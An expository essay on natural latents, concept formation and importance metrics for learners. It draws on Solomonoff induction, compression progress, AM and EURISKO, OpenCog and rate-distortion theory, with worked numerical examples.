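John Wentworth and David Lorell have proposed a test for which variables two learners must share. A latent variable is a quantity in a model that is never observed directly, such as the bias of a coin. It is a natural latent of a system if the parts of the system are independent of one another given the variable, and if any one part is enough to work out the variable.

Suppose a machine stamps three types of coin in equal numbers, which land heads 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. We take one coin and flip it in two batches of 100. We treat each batch as one part of the system because a single flip gives little information about the bias. Before seeing any flips, we expect 50 heads in the second batch. If the first batch has 80 heads, we expect about 80 in the second, so the batches carry information about each other. If we already know the coin's bias, we learn nothing more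 about the second batch from the first, which is the independence condition. If we call the coin fair whenever a batch has between 34 and 66 heads, we can identify its type correctly from one batch more than 999 times in 1,000.

Other variables fail one condition or the other.

| Variable | Are the batches independent given it? | Can either batch alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| whether the coin is fair | no | yes, almost always |
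| the bias | yes | yes, almost always |
| the bias and the very first flip | yes | no |

Someone who knows only that the coin is unfair can still learn from the first batch whether to expect many heads or few in the second. Knowing both the bias and the first flip is more than enough to make the batches independent, but the first flip cannot be determined from the second batch.

Suppose two agents make the same predictions about the flips but have different variables inside their models. Suppose also that the first agent's variable, Λ, makes the batches independent, and that the second agent's variable, Λ′, can be calculated from either batch alone. The theorem is that Λ determines Λ′. To prove it, we calculate Λ′ from each batch, and the two answers always agree. But once Λ is known, the batches are independent, so the answers are too, and independent answers can always agree only if they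 never vary. So Λ′ has just one possible value for each value of Λ.

The same reasoning gives a bound when the first condition holds only approximately:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁ ; X₂ | Λ).

The left side is the uncertainty about Λ′, in bits, that remains when Λ is known. The right side is the information that the batches X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other when Λ is known.

If both variables meet both conditions, each determines the other, so the agents can translate between them without loss. One agent may think in terms of a percentage and the other in terms of how the metal is distributed inside the coin. The theorem also implies that the bias can be calculated from an agent's much messier variable, as long as that variable accounts for everything the batches have in common. This is the view's best argument, because a predictor that captures all the shared information must store the natural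 latent in some form, although its users may still have trouble finding it.

### Two strangers and a drink

The coin argument assumes that the agents already make the same predictions. A second version of the theorem uses program lengths instead of probabilities, so it applies to Solomonoff inductors. In the accompanying story, set in a bar in a foreign country, the customer and the bartender are both Solomonoff inductors. The customer points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender points to a drawing on the menu to check, and the customer says yes and gets the drink it expected.

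It could easily have gone wrong. If the bartender sorted drinks by alcohol content and the customer sorted them by colour, a customer who pointed at something blue might have received something pink. Two examples are also far too few to eliminate most of the possible rules. The bartender and the customer must therefore have had nearly the same categories before they spoke.

Suppose the shortest description of each of eight glasses of the same drink is 10,000 bits long. Of these, 3,000 are the same for every glass, and the other 7,000 describe the bubbles, the chips in the rim and so on. The inductor looks for a string Λ that contains the common part, and describes each glass by Λ plus a remainder. As before, Λ and all the remainders together must be about as short as the shortest description of the eight glasses, and Λ with a single remainder must be about as short as the shortest description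 of that one glass.

| What Λ contains | Bits for all eight glasses | Bits for the second glass alone |
|---|---|---|
| the 3,000 common bits | 59,000 | 10,000 |
| the common bits and the rest of the first glass | 59,000 | 17,000 |
| only 2,000 of the common bits | 66,000 | 10,000 |

Only the first choice reaches both minimums. According to the theorem, if two inductors each find a string within a few bits of both minimums, a short program turns either string into the other. The program's length depends on how many bits each string is from the minimums, and includes a term proportional to the logarithm of the complexity of the data. The bartender can then make a new glass by combining the common part with fresh random details, and the customer will recognise it.

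With several kinds of drink, the inductors also have to agree on how to group the glasses. They look for groups that share no information with each other, where the glasses within each group have a natural latent. If glasses 1, 2, 5 and 7 form one such group, 3 and 4 another, and 6 and 8 a third, then no other grouping meets these conditions. Any two glasses that share information must be in the same group, and any two that share none must be in different groups. Pointing at glass 7 is therefore enough to pick out the first group.

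This result is impressive because the parties in the story have no common interest beyond getting the order right. But the story assumes two inductors that no real machine could run, and they have already divided the scene into separate drinks. This helps them in the same way that dividing the scene into leaves and a snake helped in the garden example. The inductors also have the same background knowledge and run on the same theoretical machine, though the theory allows for different machines by adding a term for translation between them to the error.

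The theorem also assumes that a natural latent exists, and most collections of strings have none. For one to exist, all the information that any two strings share must be common to every string in the collection. Such strings are easy to build by attaching different random endings to the same beginning, but nobody has shown that actual drinks come close. Even a blue drink and a pink one are both liquids in glasses, so the groups are independent only if both inductors take such background knowledge as given. The proponents' best guess is that natural latents organise this background knowledge too, which would explain how two strangers know what to take for granted.

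### Cats and tabby cats

Nested categories are a problem for the simple version of the theory. Two tabbies share information about their coats that neither shares with a black cat. A collection of cats that includes both tabbies and black cats therefore has no single natural latent, unless the learner has already set coat patterns aside. If the bartender pointed at a tabby, the customer would not know whether "one of those" meant a tabby, a cat or a pet.

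A proposal from the 2015 discussion was to judge concepts by counterfactual prediction, or how well they help predict what would have happened if things had been different. In a house where every cat is a tabby, "cat" and "tabby cat" lead to the same predictions. The predictions differ if we suppose one of the cats had been born black. A learner that uses "cat" correctly expects the black cat to purr and chase mice like the others, while a learner that has only "tabby cat" has no reason to expect anything in particular. This makes "cat" the better concept for predicting purring, with "tabby" reserved for predicting coats.

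The proposal to score the learner on counterfactuals helps most with concepts that log loss on video gives it the least reason to represent. Many of the concepts people care about, such as consent, promises and blame, are of this kind because they are largely about what would have happened otherwise. For example, a person who signs a contract freely and one who signs under a threat look almost the same on video, but they would behave very differently if the other party told them they could walk away.

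Solomonoff induction's guarantee covers only the data that actually arrive, so it doesn't ensure correct answers about what would have happened otherwise. Two programs can predict every frame of a video identically but imply different answers about what the person would have done without the threat, and nothing in the video settles which is right. Experiments can settle some cases, and a preference for short programs may settle others.

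Somebody also has to choose the counterfactuals. Endless details of the signing might have been different, including the colour of the pen and the position of every leaf outside the window. If they all count equally, the leaves will outweigh the threat, just as they outweighed the snake. We could give more weight to questions about walking away, but then the list of questions is an importance metric.

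### Concepts that compete for data

In the bar story, a category is something fixed that both parties find. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) tries to explain how concepts form and change. Astronomers merged the morning star and the evening star into Venus, and they later stopped counting Pluto as a planet. A theory of natural concepts has to allow for both kinds of revision.

Hu starts from a learner's whole experience, written as a single string, and divides it into parts. The basic requirement is that any missing part can be recovered from the others, give or take a small number of bits. The simplest case is three bits of which the third is 1 exactly when the first two differ, so any two of them determine the remaining one. Likewise, if we cut a photograph into a cat and the rest, we can recover the cat from the photograph and the rest, or the photograph from the two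 pieces. Hu calls such an arrangement a determination and each part a concept.

Many divisions pass this test, including bad ones, so Hu adds a measure of how natural a division is. If A is the whole, B and C are the parts, and K is the length of the shortest description, the excess information is

K(B) + K(C) − K(A).

The excess is the number of bits wasted by describing the parts separately. Suppose a photograph of a cat takes 10,000 bits to describe, the cat alone takes 4,000 and the rest of the picture takes 6,200. The excess is 200 bits, mostly because both descriptions have to include the cat's outline. If we cut the picture down the middle of the cat instead, the halves might take 5,500 and 5,800 bits, because both descriptions now have to include the colour and texture of the fur. The excess is then 1,300 bits, so the first cut is more natural.

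Hu acknowledges a loophole in the measure. If one part is the whole photograph and the other is empty, the excess is close to zero, but nothing has been learned. Hu relies on competition between concepts to close the loophole. Each new piece of data is added to the existing concept that needs the fewest extra bits to describe it, after an adjustment for how complicated the boundary becomes. If a grey patch at the edge of the cat takes 120 bits to describe given the cat and 300 given the sofa, it is added to the cat. A concept that covered the whole picture would keep losing patches to more specialised concepts, because no real compressor can describe everything best.

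The simplest case is k-means clustering, which assigns each data point to the group with the nearest centre. Under a basic statistical code, the nearest centre also gives the shortest description. Hu describes richer versions in which language models supply the description lengths, but reports no measurements of how well any of them recovers human concepts.

Communication works much as it did in the bar. To show somebody what counts as the cat in a video, you should only need to outline it in the first frame, and the other person's own process of competition should extend the outline to the rest. Hu proves that the total length of the hints needed to single out a division must be at least the division's excess information. So if a few examples are enough to teach a concept such as guacamole, the division behind it must have very little excess information. But a division can have very little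 excess information even if no human has ever had reason to make it.

For a resource-bounded learner, how concepts compete for data may matter more than how they are defined. Hu gives each concept a small language-model add-on that trains on the text it wins, and notes that one add-on sometimes wins nearly everything. The remedy is to merge the winner into the base model and start again, so that the next round focuses on what the winner left unexplained. The learner therefore learns the largest regularities first. It would eventually reach the smaller ones given enough rounds, but if it had only a few, it would use them all on large regularities such as the leaves.

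### Which machine, and which approximation

All of these results measure simplicity by program length, which depends on the machine, though for any two machines the difference is at most a fixed number of bits. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, thinks this limit is less reassuring than it sounds. For two fixed machines, the average complexities per symbol converge as the sequence gets longer. But for a fixed sequence, the difference between its complexities on two machines can be "literally anything", depending on which machines we choose. The second case applies to a learner deciding whether a particular concept is simple.

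Limited resources make this worse. Sterkenburg shows that any computable predictor counts as a finite approximation to Solomonoff induction on some machine, because one can design the machine to run only that predictor within the limits. "Resource-bounded Solomonoff induction" therefore doesn't refer to any one learner, and the 2015 question has a definite answer only once someone specifies the machine and the limits.

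Defenders can say that nobody would choose such a contrived machine, and that ordinary machines are similar to one another. The estimate of 100 to 500 bits for the constants in the error bound rests on this assumption, and Lattimore and Hutter add that the effects of a natural machine's quirks disappear after about a thousand cases. Hu suggests that communities agree on a machine in public, but grants that different communities may agree on different ones. These replies seem adequate for common concepts. A penalty of 500 bits will not keep a learner from finding a concept that saves a million bits over a lifetime of data, but it may if the concept saves only 50.

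A different defence appeals to convergence, but it works only for unlimited inductors. Any universal prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other universal prior gives it, so two unlimited inductors with different machines will almost surely come to make the same predictions. Limited inductors lack this guarantee. Every computable predictor has some lawful sequence that it never learns, and two predictors may have different ones. If the first gives positive probability to something to which the second gives zero, the first must also give some probability to the two of them moving towards total disagreement as they receive the same data.

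So one cannot answer the complaint about machines by citing convergence and then answer the complaint about uncomputability with an approximation, because the approximation lacks the property that the first answer relied on. Accepting only approximations that rule out the same things would restore convergence, but it would require assuming more about the world than that it is computable, and Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid such assumptions.

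Non-convergence does limited damage to natural latents, because the coin theorem doesn't depend on universal priors. It needs two agents whose predictions about the same parts agree, however they arrived at them. Without convergence, nobody can guarantee in advance that two bounded learners will agree. They may still agree in practice, and measurements on trained models can show how often they do.

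### Many natural concepts and one budget

Even if the theory is right about which concepts are natural, the error terms in its theorems count every bit equally. In the garden, there are only about 0.05 bits of uncertainty about whether a snake is present. The bound for approximate latents allows a model that leaves 0.05 bits of shared information unexplained to miss up to 0.05 bits about another agent's variable, which is all the information in the snake variable. A learner can therefore satisfy the theorem almost perfectly without having a concept of a snake.

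The version for program lengths has the same weakness, and its error term also grows with the logarithm of the data's complexity. It gives strong guarantees about concepts that carry thousands of bits, but none about a concept that carries fewer bits than the error term.

The theory also produces far too many concepts for a small budget. Hu proves that the number of divisions with at most L bits of excess is finite, and that each extra bit can roughly double the maximum. With 20 bits allowed, the maximum is more than a million. Many of those divisions may be trivial variants of each other, but plenty of unrelated things are natural by any of these tests. The wind is a natural latent for the movements of thousands of leaves, because the leaves move almost independently given the wind, and you can tell how hard it is blowing from a good look at one branch. The shape of a pond is likewise a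 natural latent for its ripples. Hu expects that a model trained on the whole internet will already use concepts that have no name and match no familiar human category.

A learner's purpose determines which of these it should use its memory for. People care about some features far more than others because more of their decisions depend on them, and this affects which categories are worth having. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, could express this mathematically because it allows some errors to be weighted more heavily than others, but someone would first have to choose the weights.

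## The case that a learner can build its own measure of importance

The commenter who raised the worry in 2015 thought a learner should be able to build its own importance metric, but gave no mechanism. Such a mechanism must specify what the learner scores, how a good score gets a concept more time or memory, and what the initial scores are. Researchers had been building such mechanisms since the 1970s. None of them requires people to label what matters, although some relied on other human help.

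### Compression progress

Schmidhuber, who invented the speed prior, proposed one candidate measure of importance in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). He argued that data are interesting to a learner with limited computing power while it is getting better at compressing them. The learner scores how quickly its description of the data gets shorter.

Suppose a learner can watch one of three screens and scores each by how much study shortens its description. The first shows static, which takes 1,000 bits per frame to describe both before and after an hour of study. The second shows a clock that the learner already describes in 2 bits per frame. The third shows a folk dance, and an hour of study cuts its description from 600 bits per frame to 450, so the dance scores highest. A learner that went wherever its predictions were worst would watch the static forever, a failure known as the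 noisy TV problem. Once the learner knows the dance, more study no longer shortens the description, and the dance scores no better than the clock.

Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, explained how the score could direct resources. A reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, gets its reward for actions that make its growing record of observations more compressible. It therefore learns to look for regularities it doesn't yet know but can learn quickly. The process starts only with what the compressor can already do, without a ranking of concepts.

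Following compression progress deals well with noise, but it would not have led the learner in the garden to model the snake. Like the neutral learner, it would have used its memory on the leaves, where it saved bits fastest. Compression progress helps more if the learner is short of time and has plenty of memory. Its progress on the leaves then slows, and eventually it can make faster progress by studying the snake.

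Interest also differs from importance. Someone who has lived in a house for twenty years learns nothing new from the stairs but still needs to remember where they are. A learner that allocated memory by compression progress would forget the stairs as soon as it understood them. Compression progress may be a good guide to what to study next, but the learner needs another rule for what to remember.

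### Whether past progress predicts future progress

A learner has to choose what to study before it knows how much it will learn, and compression progress measures only what it has already learned. The learner could train a second model to forecast its progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, list reasons this is hard. Each training target for the second model may require a whole training run, the correct targets change as the learner improves, and it is difficult to tell which items in a large batch produced an improvement. They therefore studied a much simpler forecast that uses only past progress.

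Herrmann and Schmidhuber join each new object to everything the learner has compressed so far and consider how short a description of the whole can be. The new object may be noise, it may have a pattern of its own, or it may shorten the description of things the learner already knew, as when the sight of a snake explains why the birds go quiet on some mornings. They find the last case the most interesting, and it is the one that would help a learner find concepts that connect different parts of its experience.

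The mathematics treats a description as having two parts, a model and the extra bits that pick out the actual data from everything the model allows. Imagine a learner that tries models in order of size. Usually a model that is one bit longer saves one bit elsewhere, so the total stays the same. A breakthrough is a model that makes the total shorter. Let k be the length of the best description so far, t the size of the largest models tried, and m the size of the model that gave the last breakthrough, all in bits. The chance of another breakthrough is about

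2^(−(t − m)),

give or take a factor that grows no faster than a power of the length of the data. Each extra bit of model size without a breakthrough thus roughly halves the chance that another will come. The size and number of the earlier breakthroughs make little difference compared with how recent the last one was.

How much further progress to expect depends on the prior, which in this theory describes the kind of world that produces the data. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compared three priors. The algorithmic prior is another name for the universal prior. For a gap of 100 bits between k and t, their approximations give the following values.

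| Prior | How the data arise | Chance of another breakthrough | Expected saving if one comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length prior | a monkey types the data | baseline | 2 bits |
| Algorithmic prior | a monkey types a program that prints the data | 99 times the baseline | about 50 bits |
| Speed prior | a monkey types a time limit and then a program | almost zero | about 50 bits |

Under the algorithmic prior, the learner should expect 99 × 25 = 2,475 times as much further progress as under the length prior. The general ratio is (k − t)(k − t − 1)/4, so doubling the gap k − t makes the ratio about four times as large. But the expected progress under the length prior halves with every bit of stagnation, so even a large multiple of it may be tiny.

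The speed prior gives the least encouraging result. If only quick computations produce the data, a learner that has searched for a while has probably found everything there is to find. Herrmann and Schmidhuber attribute this result partly to their measure of time. They convert model sizes to running times with the busy beaver function, the largest number of steps that a program of a given length can take before it halts. This function grows faster than any computable function, so most of the running times in the theory are physically impossible.

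Researchers ran every program up to a certain size on three very different simple computers, stopping each after 100,000 steps, to see what happens at realistic running times.

| System | How it works | Programs run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-tag system | reads the first symbol of a string, adds symbols at the end by a fixed rule, and deletes two from the front | about 120 million |
| Rule 110 | updates each cell in a row of 512 from its own state and those of its two neighbours | about 34 million |
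| Brainfuck | runs a programming language with only eight instructions, of which the experiment used seven | about 2.3 billion |

Many outputs were each produced by several programs, some short and slow, others long and fast. For each such output, Herrmann and Schmidhuber recorded how the length of the shortest available program fell as they allowed more steps. In all three systems, the average remaining progress approached zero as more time passed without an improvement. Recent progress predicted further progress, especially under the algorithmic prior. Under the speed prior, expected further progress was higher than in the theory, most clearly for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

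These experiments support the rule of giving more time to whatever has improved lately, but their data are the outputs of tiny programs, which are very different from what a learner would observe in a garden. An earlier version of the paper, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Position*, called the effect "highly sensitive" to the distribution of objects. For living things and the weather, Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect a long history of discoveries to be a better sign of further progress than the latest discovery alone, because each regularity tends to reveal more puzzles. They do not yet have a formal account of which priors behave this way.

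The forecast ignores what the data are about. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that judging data by content amounts to using a more specific prior, and that a learner can acquire such priors as it matures. It might, for instance, learn to expect more from a mathematical proof than from a string it knows to be noisy. That seems right, but these priors would still forecast compression. Herrmann and Schmidhuber do not claim the forecasts will match human interests. They point out that humans and machines have different learning architectures and knowledge, so they may not make progress on the same data. They allow, however, that all general intelligences might eventually agree on what is interesting.

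### Reuse

Solomonoff himself worked on a different way for a learner to change its priorities. Grace Solomonoff, in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, describes it from his papers. Levin's search gives a program of L bits a share 2^(−L) of the computing time. If the program needs time T to produce its answer, the search takes about

T / 2^(−L) = T · 2^L.

Ray Solomonoff called this quantity the conceptual jump size. It is an upper bound on how long the learner will take to solve a problem at a given stage of its training, up to a constant that depends on the machine's speed.

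A learner can shorten its search for a long solution by first learning part of it from an easier problem. Suppose the solution to a problem takes 40 bits to write and a microsecond to run. The search then takes 2^40 microseconds, or nearly 13 days. Suppose 25 of those bits define a concept that also solves an easier problem. If the learner meets the easier problem first, it finds the concept in 2^25 microseconds, about 34 seconds. It can then give the concept a 5-bit name. The solution to the harder problem is now 40 − 25 + 5 = 20 bits long, and the search for it takes about one second. Solomonoff called a series of problems arranged this way a training sequence.

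Here the learner scores each concept by how much it shortens solutions. It gives high-scoring concepts short names, and concepts with short names get a larger share of the search. The name lengths therefore serve as an importance metric, which starts from the machine's basic instructions and changes with every problem solved.

Short names are in limited supply. A 5-bit name takes up 1/32 of the total weight, which makes every other instruction about 0.05 bits longer. A solution with twenty instructions that doesn't use the new concept becomes about 0.9 bits longer, so it takes nearly twice as long to find. Naming a concept therefore helps only if the learner will use it often. If one instruction in 16 refers to leaves and one in 4,096 refers to a snake, the most efficient names are 4 bits and 12 bits long. Each use of the snake concept then makes a solution 256 times harder to find than a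 use of the leaf concept.

So the result depends on the problems. A sequence about treating snakebites would make "snake" easier for the learner to find, but whoever chose the sequence would have supplied the seed. Grace Solomonoff reports Alex Solomonoff's suggestion for doing without a teacher. The learner would run short searches on every piece of data it could find, accept programs that reproduce a piece well enough, and use the successes as its training sequence. This requires dividing the data into small pieces. Alex Solomonoff recognised that there are "a million ways" to do so and that the learner would have to search for a good one, and he expected the process to be very slow. The method would also favour regularities that are easy to find in small pieces of data, such as the movement of a leaf from one frame to the next, and could miss those that span long periods, such as the link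 between a promise and its fulfilment months later.

He also proposed changing a program's share of computing time while it runs. A program that has already printed most of the data correctly would get more time, and one that has printed nothing for a long while would get less, since it is probably in an endless loop. This is close to the stagnation rule that Herrmann and Schmidhuber tested. Ray Solomonoff had raised their question in a 1984 note, where he asked how likely further compression is after a given time without any.

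DreamCoder, a program-writing system that Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, is a later version of the same idea. It alternates between solving problems and searching its solutions for fragments that several share. It adds the useful fragments to its library, where later solutions can call them as single instructions. DreamCoder shows that a learner can build useful concepts by reuse. But its designers chose the problems, so it doesn't show which concepts would emerge from a stream of data that nobody had divided into problems.

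### AM and its worth values

Lenat (1976) described AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics with no particular goal and gave each concept an explicit score for its worth. AM started with 115 simple concepts about sets, such as union and equality, and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for extending them. Each concept had about 25 slots, including ones for its definition, examples and worth. AM kept an agenda of possible tasks, with the reasons for each, and repeatedly carried out the task with the best reasons. Heuristics raised and lowered the worth of concepts based on the results of these tasks.

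AM started with no concept of number. When it found very few equal sets, a heuristic prompted it to weaken the definition of equality. One of the results was "has the same length as", which led to the natural numbers. AM went on to multiplication and, by reversing it, to divisors. It then sorted numbers by how many divisors they have. It found no numbers without divisors and only one number, 1, with a single divisor, so it lowered the worth of those two concepts. Many numbers have exactly two divisors, so it raised the worth of what mathematicians call the primes. Numbers with three divisors all turned out to be perfect squares with prime square roots, which raised the worth of both concepts again.

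In the same run, AM conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes and that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. It couldn't prove anything, and it discovered no important mathematics that was new to the world. By the end of a typical run, AM had about 300 concepts. Lenat estimated that 25 of the new ones were winners, another 100 were acceptable and 60 were a waste of effort.

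AM is the best evidence so far that internal scores can lead a program to concepts people value, since nobody told it that primes matter. But Lenat wrote its 250 heuristics, and one of them is to look at the inputs for which an operation gives an extreme result. Applying this heuristic to divisors leads almost directly to the primes. The record of the run also shows that the user named many of the concepts and supplied efficient methods for finding square roots and divisors when AM's own were too slow.

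Lenat experimented with AM by altering parts of it. It kept working under many kinds of "de-tuning", and it was almost as productive after he added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry. But a few key concepts, including equality, had a very large effect on what it did, so the contents of the seed seem to have mattered a good deal. This is somewhat encouraging for bootstrapping, because supplying a few good starting concepts would be easier than getting hundreds of numbers exactly right.

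### EURISKO and the role of Lisp

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a successor that could also invent new heuristics. Each of EURISKO's concepts has two scores between 0 and 1,000. One of its tasks was to design fleets for a war game, for which Lenat's team added 146 concepts by hand, including "energy gun". One score measured the gun's worth as a weapon. It fell from 500 to 100 over many simulated battles, because ships could carry enough armour to make the gun useless. The other score measured how useful the concept had been to EURISKO's own research. It fell from 500 to 400 after EURISKO spent some time comparing the gun with other weapons, with little result.

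Only the second score comes from the program's own success at making discoveries. The first depends on who wins the battles, so its seed comes from the rules of the game. That score worked well. EURISKO's fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, again in 1982, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before the first win. Given a clear goal, EURISKO could work out for itself what mattered for reaching it.

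EURISKO also keeps a separate agenda for each topic and may stay with one topic for anything from minutes to, occasionally, days. Lenat observed that a field of research often slows down and then has another burst of discoveries. A researcher who left each topic as soon as progress levelled off would make only superficial discoveries in many fields. Lenat's observation conflicts with a strict rule of following the most recent progress. It fits better with Herrmann and Schmidhuber's expectation that, in highly structured subjects, a long record of success is a reason for patience.

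The user partly determined the choice of topic. A topic the user selected got much more weight than the others, and EURISKO's model of the user's interests affected which tasks it prioritized. Lenat found a deeper form of human influence when he tried to use AM's methods on heuristics. AM represented its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a programming language with deep roots in mathematics, and invented new ones by editing the programs. For example, supplying the same input twice turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring, both useful concepts. Similar edits to heuristics written in Lisp almost always produced rules that were useless or worse.

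Lenat concluded that AM had succeeded only because Lisp and mathematics fit together so well. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown developed this explanation and asked how much of the meaning of AM's discoveries lay in the representation. For EURISKO, Lenat designed a new language that splits each heuristic into dozens of slots, so a small edit usually produces another sensible heuristic.

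If the diagnosis is right, AM's worth values contributed less to its success than they seemed to. They could rank only the concepts that AM generated, and many of those were valuable because small edits to Lisp programs tend to produce valuable mathematics. Like the universal machine in Solomonoff induction, Lisp made some concepts easy to reach before the program had learned anything. There may be no equally good language for harm or consent, and EURISKO's language took years to develop.

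It is still unclear how much of AM's success came from Lisp, the heuristics or the scores. In 1987, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to find out.

### An economy inside the learner

Ben Goertzel's OpenCog, a software framework for general artificial intelligence, goes further in treating attention as a kind of money. Each item in memory has a short-term importance, which governs how much processing it gets, and a long-term importance, which governs whether it stays in memory. Items earn importance when they are useful to the system's processes, pay some back as rent, and pass some on to associated items. Long-term importance deals with the problem of the stairs, because an item can stay in memory while nothing new is happening to it. But a concept that nothing has used yet earns nothing, so which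 concepts become important depends on the goals the processes serve and on which items have importance to pass on.

A small calculation shows how much can depend on the starting values. It is an illustration only, with invented numbers, and doesn't reproduce OpenCog's rules. Suppose that a concept inherits importance from whatever it helps to predict. Movement in the grass helps to predict a snake, and a snake helps to predict harm. The flutter of leaves predicts none of these. The importance values r satisfy

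r = 0.5s + 0.5Pr,

where s holds the seed values and P records which concepts help to predict which. Half of a concept's importance comes from its own seed, and the other half comes from the concepts it helps to predict.

If only harm has a seed, set to 1, harm gets a value of 0.5. The snake has no seed and gets half of harm's value, or 0.25, and grass movement gets half of the snake's, or 0.125. If all four concepts have seeds of 0.25, harm gets only 0.125, all from its seed, because it predicts nothing else in the example. The snake gets 0.125 from its seed and 0.0625 from harm, and grass movement gets 0.125 from its seed and about 0.094 from the snake.

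| Concept | Seed on harm alone | Equal seeds of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Snake | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Grass movement | 0.125 | 0.219 |
| Leaf flutter | 0 | 0.125 |

With equal seeds, harm ties for last with the flutter of leaves. Changing the half-and-half split doesn't change the order, as long as both parts keep some weight. The rule does spread importance sensibly from one concept to another, but it gives concepts more importance for being useful in predicting others, and people care about harm for its own sake.

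A defender of bootstrapping could object that the example leaves out the consequences of harm, such as screams, hospital visits and talk among the neighbours. If harm helps to predict three more things, each with a seed of 0.25 and no further consequences, its importance rises to about 0.31 and it ranks first, ahead of the snake at 0.28 and grass movement at 0.27. So equal seeds can be good enough for things that affect much of what the learner sees. They work worst for things that matter to people but leave few traces, such as hidden pain.

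### How small a seed can be

The better reply is that the seed can be tiny. The recursion is linear, so dividing the seed on harm by 1,000 divides every importance value by 1,000 and keeps their proportions the same. The seed can also be a single entry. If ten things help to predict harm and ten others help to predict each of those, seeding harm alone gives importance to 110 other concepts without anyone having to list them. This may be why the commenter thought bootstrapping ought to be possible.

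A seed is also easier to adapt to changing interests than a fixed list of weights. Goodman's thirsty person needs to tell water from acid, while somebody choosing a drink to match the tablecloth needs to know only its colour. If the seed assigns importance to quenching thirst without being poisoned, importance spreads to whatever helps predict that outcome, including labels and smells. When the goal is to match the tablecloth, the learner can change the seed and recalculate the weights.

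But a seed with few entries can still need a large value for harm. If the other concepts have starting values too, harm comes first in the original chain only when its starting value is more than twice each of theirs. At exactly twice, harm, the snake and grass movement tie. Setting the other values to zero would avoid this, but then the learner would have no reason to look at the grass until it knew that moving grass predicts snakes, which it could discover only by looking.

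Compression progress could fill this gap. A learner might spend part of its time on whatever it is learning fastest, use what it finds to fill in P, and let the importance that flows from the seed decide what to keep. It would sometimes find the link between grass and snakes out of curiosity, then keep it because it is relevant to harm. Combining the two seems more promising than using either alone, but the learner could still miss a link that saves very few bits, because curiosity favours the same large regularities as log loss.

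The learner must also be able to detect the seed. Attaching a number to "harm" has no effect if the learner has no variable for harm, and a learner that already had a good one would have solved much of the problem. In practice, the seed would have to be a simpler signal that tends to accompany harm, such as a reward or a person's judgement. Importance would then spread to whatever predicts that signal, including factors that make it differ from harm.

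## The case that importance must come from goals or from people

The most promising starting points for an importance metric, such as a reward or a person's judgement, come from outside the learner. This suggests, in answer to the 2015 question, that the data never determine what matters, so a goal or a person has to. How much the outside source must supply remains open on this view, and could be anything from a full list of weights to a few yes-or-no answers.

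### One picture, two purposes

The mathematical case starts with rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression. The rate is the information that a description X̃ keeps about the original X, in bits. The distortion d(x, x̃) is a number for how bad it is to have x̃ in place of x. For each level D of average distortion, the theory gives the lowest possible rate:

R(D) = min I(X ; X̃), over all descriptions whose average distortion is at most D.

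The formula can't be applied until someone chooses the distortion function d. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, called this the theory's main problem, because an arbitrary choice of distortion is "in fact an arbitrary feature selection".

Suppose a camera photographs the garden, and two independent numbers summarize each picture. One describes the leaves and has a variance of 256, and the other describes the snake's position and has a variance of 1. If both follow bell curves, each bit used to describe a number divides its lowest achievable mean squared error, averaged over many pictures, by four. With 4 bits per picture, the best description depends on how much errors about the snake matter compared with errors about the leaves.

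| Purpose | Weight on the snake | Bits for leaves | Bits for the snake | Error on leaves | Error on the snake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a picture that looks right | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 256 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 1/16 |
| finding the snake | only the snake counts | 0 | 4 | 256 | 1/256 |

With equal weights, the snake's error stays at 1, the same as guessing its average position without looking at the picture. The descriptions in the top and bottom rows are both optimal but have nothing in common. The weight on the snake is an importance metric, and no calculation within the theory could have produced it.

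Engineers who compress real images have the same problem. Harell, De Andrade and Bajić (2022), in *Rate-Distortion in Image Coding for Machines*, considered surveillance images, which are analysed by software and rarely viewed by people. Ordinary compression uses more bits than this analysis requires, probably because its distortion measures are based on human viewers. When the researchers retrained a model to serve both people and machines, they found a trade-off. *An Efficient Adaptive Compression Method for Human Perception and Machine Vision Tasks* (2025) reports that several methods designed for machines make the picture worse for people. Its own method avoids this by keeping the full description for human viewers. In *You've Seen Enough* (2026), the user sets a target for picture quality, and training penalises quality above the target as well as below it.

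Someone who believes in natural concepts can object that the leaves and the snake are independent in the garden example, and that when features are connected, a description made for one purpose will often serve another. That is a fair point about the example, but the features of a photograph are connected too, and the trade-off remained there.

### Choosing what to predict

Few people could write down a distortion measure for speech, since nobody knows exactly which parts of a sound the listener's brain uses. Tishby and colleagues proposed that the user choose a second variable, Y, and keep whatever the signal reveals about it. Their information bottleneck method looks for the description X̃ that minimises

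I(X̃ ; X) − β · I(X̃ ; Y).

The first term is the length of the description, and the second is what it reveals about Y. β sets how many bits of description a bit of information about Y is worth. At β = 0 the best description treats every signal alike, and it becomes more detailed as β grows. Given a speech recording, the method can discard most of the speaker's voice if Y is the transcript, or most of the words if Y is the speaker's identity.

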